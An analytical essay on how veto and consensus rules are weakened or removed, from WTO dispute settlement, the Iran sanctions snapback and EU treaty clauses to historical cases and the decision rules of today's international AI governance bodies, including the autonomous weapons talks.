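If a veto preserves the default outcome, members can weaken it by changing the default, as they did for trade disputes in 1995. Until then, governments adopted the rulings of dispute panels by consensus, so a country that lost a case could block the ruling against it. Under the WTO's rules, members adopt a panel's report within 60 days unless a party appeals or there is a consensus to reject it. Rejection would require the winner's agreement and has never happened. The same "reverse consensus" applies to setting up a panel, adopting rulings on appeal, and authorizing the winner to retaliate.

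Governments accepted near-automatic rulings partly because they could appeal a bad one. Appeals went to a seven-member Appellate Body, with three members hearing each case. Its members served four-year terms, and filling a vacancy required ordinary consensus.

The United States complained that the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body exceeded its powers, missed its deadlines and treated its own past rulings as binding precedents. It blocked one reappointment in 2016 and all new appointments from 2017. By 11 December 2019 only one member was left, too few to hear a case.

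The United States has blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which now has no members. A government that loses before a panel can still appeal to it, which leaves the panel's ruling without legal force. Indonesia did so in December 2022, after a panel ruled against its ban on exporting nickel ore in a case brought by the EU. Blocking appointments has in effect restored the veto that losing governments had over rulings until 1995. In response, the EU, China and a number of other members agreed in 2020 to send appeals among themselves to arbitrators, but this does not help them against a country that has not joined.

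### The Iran snapback

The Security Council reversed a default in July 2015, when it endorsed a deal limiting Iran's nuclear programme. In return for the limits, the Council would lift the sanctions it had imposed between 2006 and 2010. Western governments feared that if Iran later broke the deal, Russia or China would veto new sanctions. The negotiators therefore agreed on a "snapback", which Resolution 2231 set out in four steps:

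1. A state that is a participant in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes to be "significant non-performance" by another.
2. If no member proposes a resolution to continue the sanctions relief within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. The Council votes within 30 days of the notification.
4. Unless it adopts the resolution, the old sanctions return at midnight after the thirtieth day.

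Any permanent member of the Security Council can ordinarily veto a proposal to restore sanctions. Under the snapback in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, any permanent member in the deal could restore them by notifying the Council of a serious breach and then vetoing the resolution to continue sanctions relief. Germany, which was in the deal but had no veto, could also start the process, but it needed other states to defeat the resolution.

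Galbraith (2015), in *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, uses the term "trigger termination" for a clause that lets a specified state or body end a Council decision later. The clause sets who can pull the trigger, what standard they must apply, and how long the trigger takes to have effect. Changing any of these changes the balance of power. For example, the clause could require two permanent members to act together, or a majority of the Council, and it could require proof instead of a belief. Galbraith thought the Council should use such clauses more often, because members who can later end a decision have less reason to block it at the start. She also thought that letting a single state pull the trigger was justified for the Iran deal but generally made termination too easy.

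John Bolton, a former American ambassador to the UN, warned in 2015 that the Iran deal's snapback provision created a precedent that others could use to defeat American vetoes. Sievers and Daws (2015), in *Will the Iran Plan of Action “snapback” provision have a wider impact*, replied that any permanent member could have blocked the provision by vetoing Resolution 2231. A future snapback could therefore limit vetoes only if their holders agreed to it beforehand, usually because they wanted the rest of the bargain.

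The first attempt to use the snapback failed. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and claimed two years later that it could still trigger the snapback. In a letter to the Council (United Nations, 2020), it argued that leaving a non-binding political arrangement did not affect its right under the resolution. Thirteen of the fifteen members rejected the claim, and the Council's president took no action on it. In September 2020 the United States announced that the sanctions were back, but almost every other government ignored the announcement.

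### From the return of sanctions to the 2026 veto

France, Germany and Britain triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025, less than two months before their right to use it expired. They cited Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium, which was more than 40 times the agreed limit, according to Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025). China, Russia and Iran replied that the three had no standing to trigger it, because they had kept some of their own sanctions and had sided with the United States after it left the nuclear deal.

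On 19 September the Security Council rejected a South Korean draft to continue sanctions relief for Iran, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). A week later, a Chinese and Russian proposal to extend the deal by six months failed by the same vote. The sanctions returned on 27 September. Russia and China could not veto their return because there was no resolution to restore them.

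Enforcing the sanctions, however, required further decisions, and the usual default of no action without agreement applied to these. The snapback revived a Council committee to oversee the sanctions and a panel of experts to investigate violations. The committee has the same fifteen members as the Council and decides by consensus. Russia and China maintained that neither body legally existed, but they could still object to the committee's proposals.

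According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026), the committee had no chair because the dispute had stopped the Council from assigning its committee chairs for the year. By June 2026 the committee had not met, and it had approved none of the eight experts the UN secretariat had proposed for the panel. Russia and China also appear to have blocked an American request to update the list of sanctioned people and companies.

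In March the United States used its month as Council president to take over the chair's duties and draft a report on the committee's work. Russia and China blocked the report but could not block the meeting where the United States had hoped to present it. The Council approved the agenda in a procedural vote, by eleven votes to two with two abstentions. Colombia tried the same approach in June and also had no report to present.

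| Decision | Default outcome | What it takes to avoid the default |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting a WTO panel report, if nobody appeals | Members adopt it | Consensus to reject it |
| Appointing an Appellate Body member | The seat stays empty | Consensus to appoint |
| Continuing relief for Iran after a notification | Sanctions return | Nine Council votes and no veto |
| Choosing the Iran panel's experts | No experts | Consensus in the committee |
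| Renewing the Iran panel's mandate | The panel ends | Nine Council votes and no veto |

The panel was also due to expire on 26 September 2026, whereas the committee has no fixed term, according to The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*. The United States proposed renewing the panel for a year. On 17 September eleven members voted in favour and Pakistan and Somalia abstained, but Russia and China voted against, and their vetoes ended the panel.

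Russia argued that Resolution 2231 had expired in October 2025 and that the meeting therefore had no legal basis, according to Anadolu. France answered that the snapback had restored the older resolution that created the panel. Both vetoing states could have let the renewal pass by abstaining, but that might have looked like admitting that the sanctions were back in force.

The vetoes removed a panel that had never had any members. The committee's consensus rule had already kept it from starting work, without a public vote or an entry in any tally of vetoes. Lederer reports that the sanctions remain in effect, including a freeze on Iranian assets and a ban on arms deals. But Russia and China do not consider themselves bound by them, and the Council has lost what the American delegate called its main source of impartial reporting on violations. A ban is much less effective if two of the target's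 most important partners reject it and no UN expert investigates their trade.

The negotiators of Resolution 2231 might have avoided this by reversing the later defaults as well. They could have given the panel an open-ended mandate and let the Secretary-General appoint its experts. Sievers and Daws note that some sanctions committees have occasionally used "negative consensus", under which a proposal passes unless all members reject it. Under that rule, the eight experts could have started work despite Russian and Chinese objections. But a committee normally needs consensus to adopt such a rule, so the time to demand it was 2015, when Russia and China wanted a deal. Russia and China might have refused, and the negotiators were more concerned with how to bring sanctions back than with who would monitor them.

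The veto of 17 September triggered an Assembly debate on 1 October. China blamed the dispute on the US withdrawal from the deal and on two rounds of strikes against Iran. The EU's delegate argued that experts were needed more than ever. The Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, acknowledged that such debates "cannot substitute for effective" Council action, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

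After the Iran vote, France's ambassador promised to study how to enforce the sanctions. One option was for France, Germany, Britain and the United States to form their own monitoring team. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, had done this for North Korea in October 2024, after Russia vetoed the renewal of a similar panel that March. Russia and China could not veto the new team's creation or its reports, but they could dismiss its findings as the work of Iran's opponents. That objection would have been harder to make against experts chosen by the UN.

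## Why are veto rules hard to remove, and how have some been removed?

Getting around a veto leaves the rule in place. To abolish the rule, members normally have to amend the body's founding treaty, and the states that hold the veto can usually block the amendment too. Political scientists call this protection against change "entrenchment".

Under Article 108 of the UN Charter, an amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of the General Assembly. Two-thirds of UN members, now 129 of 193, must then ratify it, including all five permanent members. Each state ratifies through its own constitutional process. In the United States that takes two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators could block an amendment that every other country wanted.

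Article 109 of the UN Charter lets members call a conference to review the whole Charter. No permanent member can veto the decision to hold a conference, but each can block any resulting amendment by refusing to ratify it. The General Assembly agreed in principle in 1955 to hold a conference, but none has taken place.

A permanent member that opposes an amendment in the Assembly may still ratify it later. In December 1963 the Assembly voted by 97 to 11 to enlarge the Security Council. Of the permanent members, only China voted in favour. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained. All five had ratified the amendment by the end of August 1965. Newly independent African and Asian states were pressing for seats, and a refusal would have offended them. The permanent members also gave up little, because the amendment added elected seats and left their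 vetoes unchanged.

### Treaty change and passerelle clauses

Any EU government can block an ordinary treaty revision. Passerelle clauses offer a shortcut to qualified majority voting, but governments must agree unanimously to use one. The general clause, Article 48(7) of the EU Treaty, works in four steps:

1. The European Council notifies national parliaments that it intends to make the switch.
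2. Any national parliament can stop it by objecting within six months.
3. The European Parliament must consent by a majority of all its members.
4. The European Council must adopt the decision unanimously.

The foreign-policy clause, Article 31(3), requires only a unanimous vote of the European Council. Neither clause covers decisions with military or defence implications. The general clause also excludes four subjects, which former member of the European Parliament Andrew Duff lists in *If Enlargement Fails, So Will the Union* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). One is the voting procedure for Article 7, so governments cannot use the clause to stop member states from shielding each other.

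Duff proposes that four-fifths of the governments (22 of 27), representing two-thirds of the EU's population, should be able to activate the general clause. But his proposal is itself a treaty amendment, which all 27 would have to ratify.

EU governments have never used the general clause, but they did use an earlier one. The Treaty of Amsterdam, in force from 1999, kept most decisions on asylum and immigration under unanimity for five years. After that the Council was to decide, unanimously, which of them to move to qualified majority voting. In December 2004 it moved most rules on border checks and illegal immigration but left legal immigration under unanimity, as Germany wanted. Britain, Ireland and Denmark were wary of common rules, but they already had opt-outs and so did not have to accept the results.

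### Self-stable voting rules

In *Choosing How to Choose* (2004), the economists Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson studied which voting rules survive. They call a rule self-stable if no alternative could win enough votes to replace it under the rule's own terms. Simple majority is therefore self-stable if no other rule has majority support, while unanimity is self-stable if, for each alternative, at least one member prefers unanimity.

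Suppose five states vote on a series of proposals. Each state gains one point when a proposal it supports passes and loses one when a proposal it opposes passes. In the first case, every state independently supports half of all proposals. In the second, one state is content with things as they are and supports only one proposal in ten.

| Votes required | Five similar states: points for each per 100 proposals | One contented state: points for each of the other four | Points for the contented state |
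|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18.8 | 18.8 | −21.3 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 7.5 | −2.5 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Five similar states would all vote to replace unanimity with simple majority, so unanimity is not self-stable among them. If one state is contented, however, it loses from any lower threshold and vetoes the reform, even though each of the others would gain thirty times as much under simple majority.

Simple majority would also survive in the second group. The contented state would like to restore unanimity, but it would need two more votes, and no other state would support it. Both rules are self-stable in this group, so the group keeps whichever one it started with.

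Barberà and Jackson also consider constitutions with one threshold for ordinary decisions and another for changing that threshold. The EU's treaties set two such thresholds. Most laws need only a qualified majority, but returning a subject to unanimity requires all 27 governments to agree, so a government that regretted losing its veto over trade policy could not get it back alone.

The Security Council vetoes will remain as long as any one permanent member wants to keep them. Britain and France no longer cast theirs and might lose less than the others if the vetoes were removed, but China, Russia and the United States would also have to consent.

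The model assumes that states judge a rule only by the decisions they expect it to produce. It leaves out that other states can pay them, threaten them or set up a new organisation without them, and past removals of vetoes depended heavily on these tactics.

### The liberum veto in Poland–Lithuania

In the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, any deputy in the parliament, the Sejm, could end a session and void every law it had passed. Nobles valued this liberum veto as protection against domination by the king, who might bribe or bully a majority. A deputy first used it to end a session in 1652. Under Augustus III, who reigned from 1733 to 1763, only one Sejm passed any laws.

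The rule also suited foreign governments, which needed to bribe only one deputy. In 1768 Russia made the Sejm confirm the veto in a set of permanent laws that Russia guaranteed. Four years later, Russia, Prussia and Austria seized almost a third of the country's territory in the first partition.

Polish reformers eventually abolished the liberum veto through a procedure it did not cover. Nobles could form a confederation, a sworn league for a particular purpose, and a Sejm that met as a confederation decided by majority. The Sejm that opened in 1788 met in this form while Russia was at war with the Ottoman Empire. On 3 May 1791, while many opponents were still away for Easter, the Sejm adopted a constitution that abolished the veto.

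The constitution lasted little more than a year because the reformers, who had overcome the veto holders in the Sejm, could not defeat Russia, which benefited from the veto. Polish opponents of the constitution asked Russia for help, and Russian troops invaded in May 1792. Russia and Prussia carried out a second partition in 1793, and a third, with Austria, ended the state in 1795.

### The Articles of Confederation

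The first constitution of the United States, the Articles of Confederation, required all thirteen state legislatures to approve an amendment. Congress had no power to tax, so in 1781 it asked the states for an amendment letting it charge a 5% duty on imports to pay its war debts. Rhode Island refused, and the plan failed. New York blocked a second attempt in 1786 by attaching conditions that Congress would not accept. Congress also often had too few states present to act, and Alexander Hamilton compared it to the Polish Sejm.

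In 1787 delegates met in Philadelphia with instructions to revise the Articles of Confederation. Instead they wrote a new constitution, which would take effect among the states that ratified it as soon as nine had done so. A state that refused would only keep itself out of the new union, whereas under the Articles a single state's refusal could block an amendment for all thirteen.

In June 1788, New Hampshire became the ninth state to ratify the Constitution. Rhode Island, which had sent no delegates to Philadelphia, held out until May 1790. It ratified by 34 votes to 32, days after the US Senate had passed a bill to cut off trade with it.

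The rule that nine states could ratify the Constitution broke the amendment procedure in the Articles of Confederation, which required all thirteen to agree. James Madison defended the nine-state rule by arguing that it would be absurd to let one state decide the fate of the other twelve. But the delegates had also, in return, given the small states an equal vote in the new Senate. The Constitution still forbids taking that equality from a state without its consent, so the bargain gave each state a new veto over that change.

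### From the Luxembourg compromise to the Single European Act

The European Community reduced its members' vetoes without breaking its own rules. The 1957 Treaty of Rome scheduled a move to qualified majority voting on several subjects for January 1966. In mid-1965 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, withdrew his ministers from Council meetings, partly to prevent the change.

France returned in January 1966 under the Luxembourg compromise, which promised further talks whenever a state's very important interests were at stake. France insisted that these talks had to continue until everyone agreed. The other five governments disagreed, and the text recorded the disagreement. The treaty stayed the same, but for years ministers rarely voted, even when no such interests were at stake.

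Since the Luxembourg Compromise had no legal force, a majority could ignore it. In May 1982 Britain tried to block an increase in farm prices to get a better deal on its budget contributions. The other governments held a vote and passed the increase.

Where the European Community's treaty itself required unanimity, supporters of majority voting had to persuade every member to change it. By 1985 governments feared that Europe's economy was falling behind those of the United States and Japan. The European Commission listed about 300 measures that would remove the remaining barriers to trade by the end of 1992. Margaret Thatcher's government disliked treaty change but wanted those measures, and any other government could have vetoed many of them.

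At a summit in Milan that June, the Italian chair called a vote on opening treaty negotiations. Britain, Denmark and Greece voted against and lost by seven to three. A majority could open the talks, but all ten governments had to approve any resulting treaty, along with Spain and Portugal, which joined in January 1986.

The Single European Act took effect in July 1987 and introduced qualified majority voting for most single-market laws, but kept unanimity for taxation, the free movement of people and workers' rights. An outvoted state could sometimes keep stricter national standards. Poorer members secured a commitment to regional aid, which EU leaders agreed in 1988 to double. In Barberà and Jackson's terms, the single-market plan changed what governments expected to gain, because each now wanted many decisions that others might block.

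### The attempt of 2026

Orbán's defeat in April 2026 removed the leader who had used the EU veto most. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen suggested "using the momentum" to bring in majority voting on foreign policy, according to The New Union Post (2026). Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, urged governments to activate the foreign-policy passerelle immediately, before another government with Orbán's tactics took office. But Table.Media's *Why there will be no end to the unanimity requirement* (2026) reported that smaller states were already holding the change back by the end of April.

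The eleven governments that wrote to the EU's foreign-policy chief, Kaja Kallas, in September were Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Romania, Spain and Sweden. They account for about 63% of the EU's population but only 41% of its member states. None of the three Baltic states signed, according to *11 EU members push to curb foreign policy vetoes* (Nuttall, 2026).

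Their letter asked the EU to examine the treaty provisions that allow a switch to majority voting. In the meantime, it asked governments to abstain constructively more often, give well-founded reasons for blocking a decision and stop linking foreign policy to unrelated disputes. The requests to governments depend on self-restraint, since a government that wants a concession can easily find a respectable reason for its veto, as Hungary did under Orbán.

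Some supporters of reform use the veto themselves. Germany signed the letter, but it had blocked sanctions on Israeli politicians, according to the legal scholars Matthias Goldmann and Alberto Alemanno in *Towards Qualified Majority Voting in EU Foreign Policy* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). They suggest that majority voting could include an emergency brake. Article 31(2) already lets a government stop certain majority votes on foreign policy for "vital and stated reasons of national policy". Such a brake might reassure doubtful governments, but if they used it freely, it would restore much of the veto, as the Luxembourg compromise did.

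The Commission published its own package, *Preparing for a wider Union*, on 6 October. It asked governments to use passerelle clauses for sanctions, human rights, civilian missions, tax fraud and avoidance, energy taxation and social protection, according to EUalive's *Commission sets out how the EU would absorb new members* (2026). It also suggested qualified majority voting on intermediate steps in membership talks, such as opening a cluster of subjects. Under that rule, Hungary alone could not have stopped Ukraine's talks in 2025 or September 2026. The decision to start talks and the final accession treaty would still need unanimity.

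### Limits on new members' votes

The package would also treat new members differently from existing ones. For fifteen years after joining, a country that seriously breached the Union's values could lose its vote in the Council. According to EUalive's *Enlargement review* (2026), the suspension would take effect unless a qualified majority of the Council rejected it. Two new members therefore could not protect each other with a single veto.

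A safeguard that applies only to new members is easier to introduce than a reform of Article 7. Existing members would give up none of their own protection, and applicants may accept it because they want to join. All members must ratify each accession treaty anyway, so governments that fear another Orbán can refuse to ratify without the safeguard.

Critics object to the unequal treatment. Corina Stratulat of the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, accepts a temporary safeguard but points out that existing members can also abandon the rule of law. She wants the EU to use the fifteen years to strengthen enforcement against all members. In *Preparing for a Wider (But More Unequal) Union*, Spieker (2026) argues that the safeguard violates the equality of member states and of their citizens. He also doubts that it counts as an "adjustment" to the treaties, the kind of change an accession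 treaty may make.

### The opposing governments and the October summit

Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, called the veto a "red line" in September, according to the Russian state outlet Vesti. He argued that it keeps the EU viable by forcing members to compromise. Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, fears that a majority could make decisions against her country's vital interests. Many smaller states worry about domination by larger ones.

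Replying to Meloni, Buti and Messori (2025) argue in *Veto Power Does Not Protect the National Interest* that a government that blocks others may find them less willing to help it later. That is a good reason to use a veto sparingly, but it does not show that a government would be better off without one, because it can keep the veto for the rare decision that would seriously harm it.

Reform could also make future cooperation harder. A reader commenting on Goldmann and Alemanno's article observes that unanimity helped persuade states to give the EU powers. Governments that expect to lose their vetoes later may refuse to hand over more powers. The passerelle clauses partly address this risk because they require unanimity, so no state can lose its veto without agreeing to it.

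The European Council discussed the package on 15 October but only "took note" of it, according to Europa Press's *Los líderes europeos defienden reformar la UE para prepararla a su ampliación* (2026). The leaders agreed that the EU needed internal reforms before it enlarged, but they did not activate a passerelle clause. They also removed from their draft conclusions a target of finishing Montenegro's membership negotiations by the end of the year.

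Work on the safeguards for new members went further. *EU members discuss safeguard clauses for new accessions* (The New Union Post, 2026) reports that governments began discussing them in late October, particularly with Montenegro's accession in mind. The Commission had already drafted legal texts for the clauses. Governments were negotiating limits on the votes of countries that had not yet joined, but were leaving their own vetoes unchanged.

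### What made removal possible

The Polish and American reformers did not get the consent of everyone who held a veto. The Poles used a procedure in which the veto did not apply, and the Americans replaced the whole system under a new ratification rule. The European Community obtained every government's consent by offering a single market, exceptions for sensitive subjects and regional aid. In all three cases, the outcome without reform had become hard to tolerate because of foreign seizure of territory, unpaid debts or economic decline.

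Replacing an institution works best when the reformers can manage without the members that refuse. Nine American states could form a workable union without Rhode Island, but a new United Nations without China, Russia or the United States would lack the states whose cooperation it most needed. The UN replaced the League of Nations and its unanimity rule after 1945, but the great powers that made this possible gave themselves vetoes in the new organisation.

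EU governments can partly get around a veto by signing a separate treaty. In December 2011 Britain vetoed an EU treaty change on budget discipline, and 25 of the other 26 governments signed a separate treaty instead. It needed ratification by only twelve euro-area countries, so no single state could stop it, and it took effect in January 2013. A separate treaty on foreign policy might work the same way, but its members could not use the EU's institutions freely or change the EU's own voting rules.

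While Orbán was in office, he could have vetoed any attempt to activate a passerelle clause. His defeat removed that obstacle, but also much of the pressure to act.

Three successful removals are too few to establish a general rule, especially as they come from very different institutions. They are also not fully independent, since the Americans knew about the Polish veto and cited it as a warning. Looking only at successes also makes outside pressure seem more effective than it is. Despite the war debts, Rhode Island and New York did not accept the import duty, and the Polish nobility kept the liberum veto for nineteen years after the first partition.

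## How do today's international AI bodies take decisions?

In most international bodies that deal with AI, a single government can usually block a decision that could create legal obligations, but decisions that a majority can take are usually only advisory.

| Body | What it can decide | Rule | Who can block alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | Content of its own reports | The General Assembly appoints its members by majority | No state |
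| UN Global Dialogue on AI | Nothing binding | The co-chairs summarise the discussion | No state |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Changes to the treaty | Every party must accept an amendment | Every party |
| Network of AI institutes | Joint tests and research | Each institute chooses whether to take part | No one |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | New protocols, for states that accept them | Consensus | Every party |
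| UN General Assembly | Recommendations | Majority vote | No state |
| UN Security Council | Binding measures on peace and security | Nine votes and no veto | Each permanent member |

### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed without a vote to create two bodies for civilian AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and publish a yearly summary of research on the technology's opportunities and risks. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, companies and researchers, which the Assembly scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

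The Secretary-General chose the panel's 40 experts after an open call, with no more than two of the same nationality or affiliation. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate argued that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate.

If appointments had required consensus, the American objection would have left the AI panel without members, just as Russia and China kept the UN's Iran panel without experts. When the three-year terms end, a majority will again be enough to appoint the next members.

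Governments do not approve the reports of the UN's scientific panel on AI. By contrast, the member governments of the UN's climate panel approve the summary of each major report line by line and by consensus, so one government can hold out for softer wording. The AI panel avoids that pressure, but the UN General Assembly told it to keep its reports "non-prescriptive", so it can describe a danger but cannot tell governments what to do about it. At the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, two co-chairs write the summary, which does not commit any government to anything.

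### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, adopted a treaty on AI in May 2024. States that join must make sure public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They can choose how to address risks from private companies, and they do not have to apply the treaty to national security.

The treaty's Conference of the Parties can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the text and help settle disputes. The parties must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the treaty taking effect. A single party could therefore block majority voting and keep a veto over later decisions.

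An amendment to the treaty takes effect only when every party has accepted it. The parties must also agree unanimously before inviting a state that is outside the Council of Europe and did not help negotiate the treaty. The treaty provides for one kind of exclusion, which lets the Conference restrict the participation of a state that the Council of Europe has expelled for serious violations of the Council's principles, as it expelled Russia in 2022.

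### Voluntary cooperation and China's proposal

Ten governments and the EU's executive agreed in 2024 to link their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. The network first met that November in San Francisco, and in 2025 it took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members run joint tests and compare methods. Members cannot make an institute join a project it dislikes, so it does not need a veto.

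International AI summits can issue a declaration without every participant's agreement. In February 2025 the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration, and about 60 signatories issued it without them.

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, probably to be based in Shanghai. The announcement described its purpose as closer cooperation and wider access to AI but did not set out a voting rule. Other organisations that China helped to found use different rules, so they give little indication of which one the new body would adopt. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic group, decides by agreement without a vote. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank uses weighted votes, and China's share of about 26% lets it block the most important decisions, which require 75%, much as the United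 States can at the IMF.

### The Security Council's debates

The Security Council has the strongest legal powers of any body in the table. It held its first meeting on AI in July 2023, under a British presidency, and debated the subject again in December 2024 and September 2025. None of these meetings ended in a vote on a resolution about AI.

In 2023 Russia's delegate questioned whether AI belonged in the UN Security Council. In a 2025 Council debate, an American official rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI. If two permanent members object in principle, other members have little reason to draft a binding resolution.

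### Autonomous weapons under consensus

The longest test of consensus in this field concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed them for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (Deen, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026). The convention has 128 parties and deals with each type of weapon in a separate protocol, which applies only to the states that accept it. In 1995 the parties banned blinding lasers before any army had used them (日本時事新聞, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*, 2026).

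A minority that included the United States and Russia used the consensus rule to block treaty talks at the 2021 review conference, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In 2023 the parties gave an expert group the more modest task of formulating "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without settling whether that instrument would be binding, according to a UN document (2025).

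The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. It agreed that commanders must remain responsible for these weapons, limit where and how long they operate, and be able to switch them off where feasible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) pointed out that the group had mostly restated general principles of the law of war. A ban on weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict had wide support but did not get into the final text.

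The parties met in Geneva on 16 November 2026 to decide what to do next. The United States wanted a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029. It argued that governments could update such a document more easily and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states wanted a draft protocol within a year. A clear majority supported a third proposal, for a protocol by 2028.

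Russia blocked the opening session in a dispute over the EU's right to speak. The conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, so it met informally all week and could not formally review the convention. According to Varella's *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (2024), Russia had used a similar tactic in 2024, when it demanded limits on observers before it would confirm the rules. Under the convention's consensus practice, an objection can stop a meeting from formally starting, whereas no state could veto such procedural questions in the Security Council.

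In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how, when a delegation objected to a phrase in the proposal for a protocol, the drafters put it in square brackets, often next to a weaker alternative. To remove the brackets, supporters had to persuade the objector or give up the phrase. By Thursday evening, every operative part of the text was in brackets.

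| Stage | What the expert group would do | What it would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate | A binding protocol |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", a term nobody could clearly explain |
| Friday night | Negotiate | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate by consensus | An instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
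| Saturday, by 3:30 | Elaborate by consensus | An instrument of undecided legal status |

Løvold favours a treaty. The last talks took place behind closed doors, and the final document does not name the states that objected. But Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, also told Deen that the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was removed at Russia's insistence.

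The majority conceded so much partly because the expert group's mandate was ending, and without a new decision the talks would have stopped. Governments that wanted a treaty had more to lose from that than Russia did. Latvia had faced the same problem two months earlier over the EU's sanctions list.

The majority did gain a stronger mandate for the group, which previously had to collect elements for a document and must now write one. The group will meet for ten days a year, as the United States proposed, and report in 2028, as the treaty's supporters wanted. 日本時事新聞 reports that the group must also recommend whether the parties should adopt the text as a binding protocol. That recommendation also requires consensus, so Russia or the United States can block it again.

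### Majority votes in the General Assembly

Supporters of a treaty have also taken the question to the General Assembly. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member, has voted on autonomous weapons each year since 2023.

| Year | In favour | Against | Abstaining | States voting against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
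| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The requests became stronger. In 2023 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The 2024 resolution set up talks in New York that were open to every state for the first time, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. The 2025 text asked the convention's parties to finish their work on the elements "with a view to future negotiations". On 29 October 2026 the committee called on the parties to move to negotiations, but three weeks later they failed to agree to do so.

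These votes showed how few states were opposed, and the New York talks included the roughly one-third of UN members outside the convention. But the resolutions of 2025 and 2026 left the main decision to the convention's parties, who had to decide by consensus.

The United States supported a UN resolution on military AI in 2024 but voted against a similar one in 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The US delegation feared that the 2025 resolution could lead to a global regime with central control over the technology.

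### A treaty without the objectors

The convention may offer a way around consensus. Under Article 8, any party can propose a new protocol, and the UN Secretary-General must call a negotiating conference if a majority of the parties agree. Stop Killer Robots (2026) puts that majority at 65. Only 30 UN members did not vote for the October 2026 resolution, so even if all 30 are parties to the convention, more than 90 other parties voted for it.

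Supporting a resolution is easier than joining a negotiation that Russia and the United States oppose, so some of the 90 might not join. The conference would also need a rule for adopting its text. The general law of treaties sets a two-thirds majority as the default, but the states attending could choose consensus, which the convention's parties have always used.

Governments have already adopted one weapons treaty by majority vote. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. Days later the UN General Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The treaty binds only the states that join it, and neither Russia nor the United States has ratified it.

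The main argument for keeping consensus is that a treaty matters little if the main military powers stay outside it. Japan told the UN in 2024 that effective rules needed the participation of states with advanced technology. A treaty without China, North Korea, Russia and the United States would restrict Japan's weapons but not those of its neighbours. The ban on cluster munitions supports this concern. Norway led talks on the ban outside the convention in 2007 and 2008. More than 100 states joined, but Russia and Ukraine did not, and both have used cluster munitions in their war.

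Even so, a state can refuse to join a treaty, so it does not need a veto over the text to avoid being bound by it. Russia's veto in Geneva also let it stop other states from using the convention to write rules for themselves. Those states can still negotiate elsewhere, as they did on cluster munitions. A separate treaty could put political pressure on governments that stay out, which may be one reason to block it. Deen reports that the states most committed to binding rules are increasingly willing to leave the convention if it remains blocked. They may first wait for the expert group's report in 2028.

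### Exceptions to the pattern

The clearest exception is the EU's AI Act of 2024, a binding law that needed only a qualified majority in the Council. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for the most general AI models. They needed a fourth government to block the law and did not find one. Negotiators softened the rules, and all 27 governments endorsed the result in February 2024. The EU has a court and shared institutions that other international bodies lack. The Act also does not cover military uses, the subject on which the Geneva talks stalled.

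The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, makes recommendations by mutual agreement, so any member can block one by voting against it. Its members agreed on principles for AI this way in 2019, even though the principles are not binding. If a member abstains, the others can go ahead, but the recommendation does not apply to that member.

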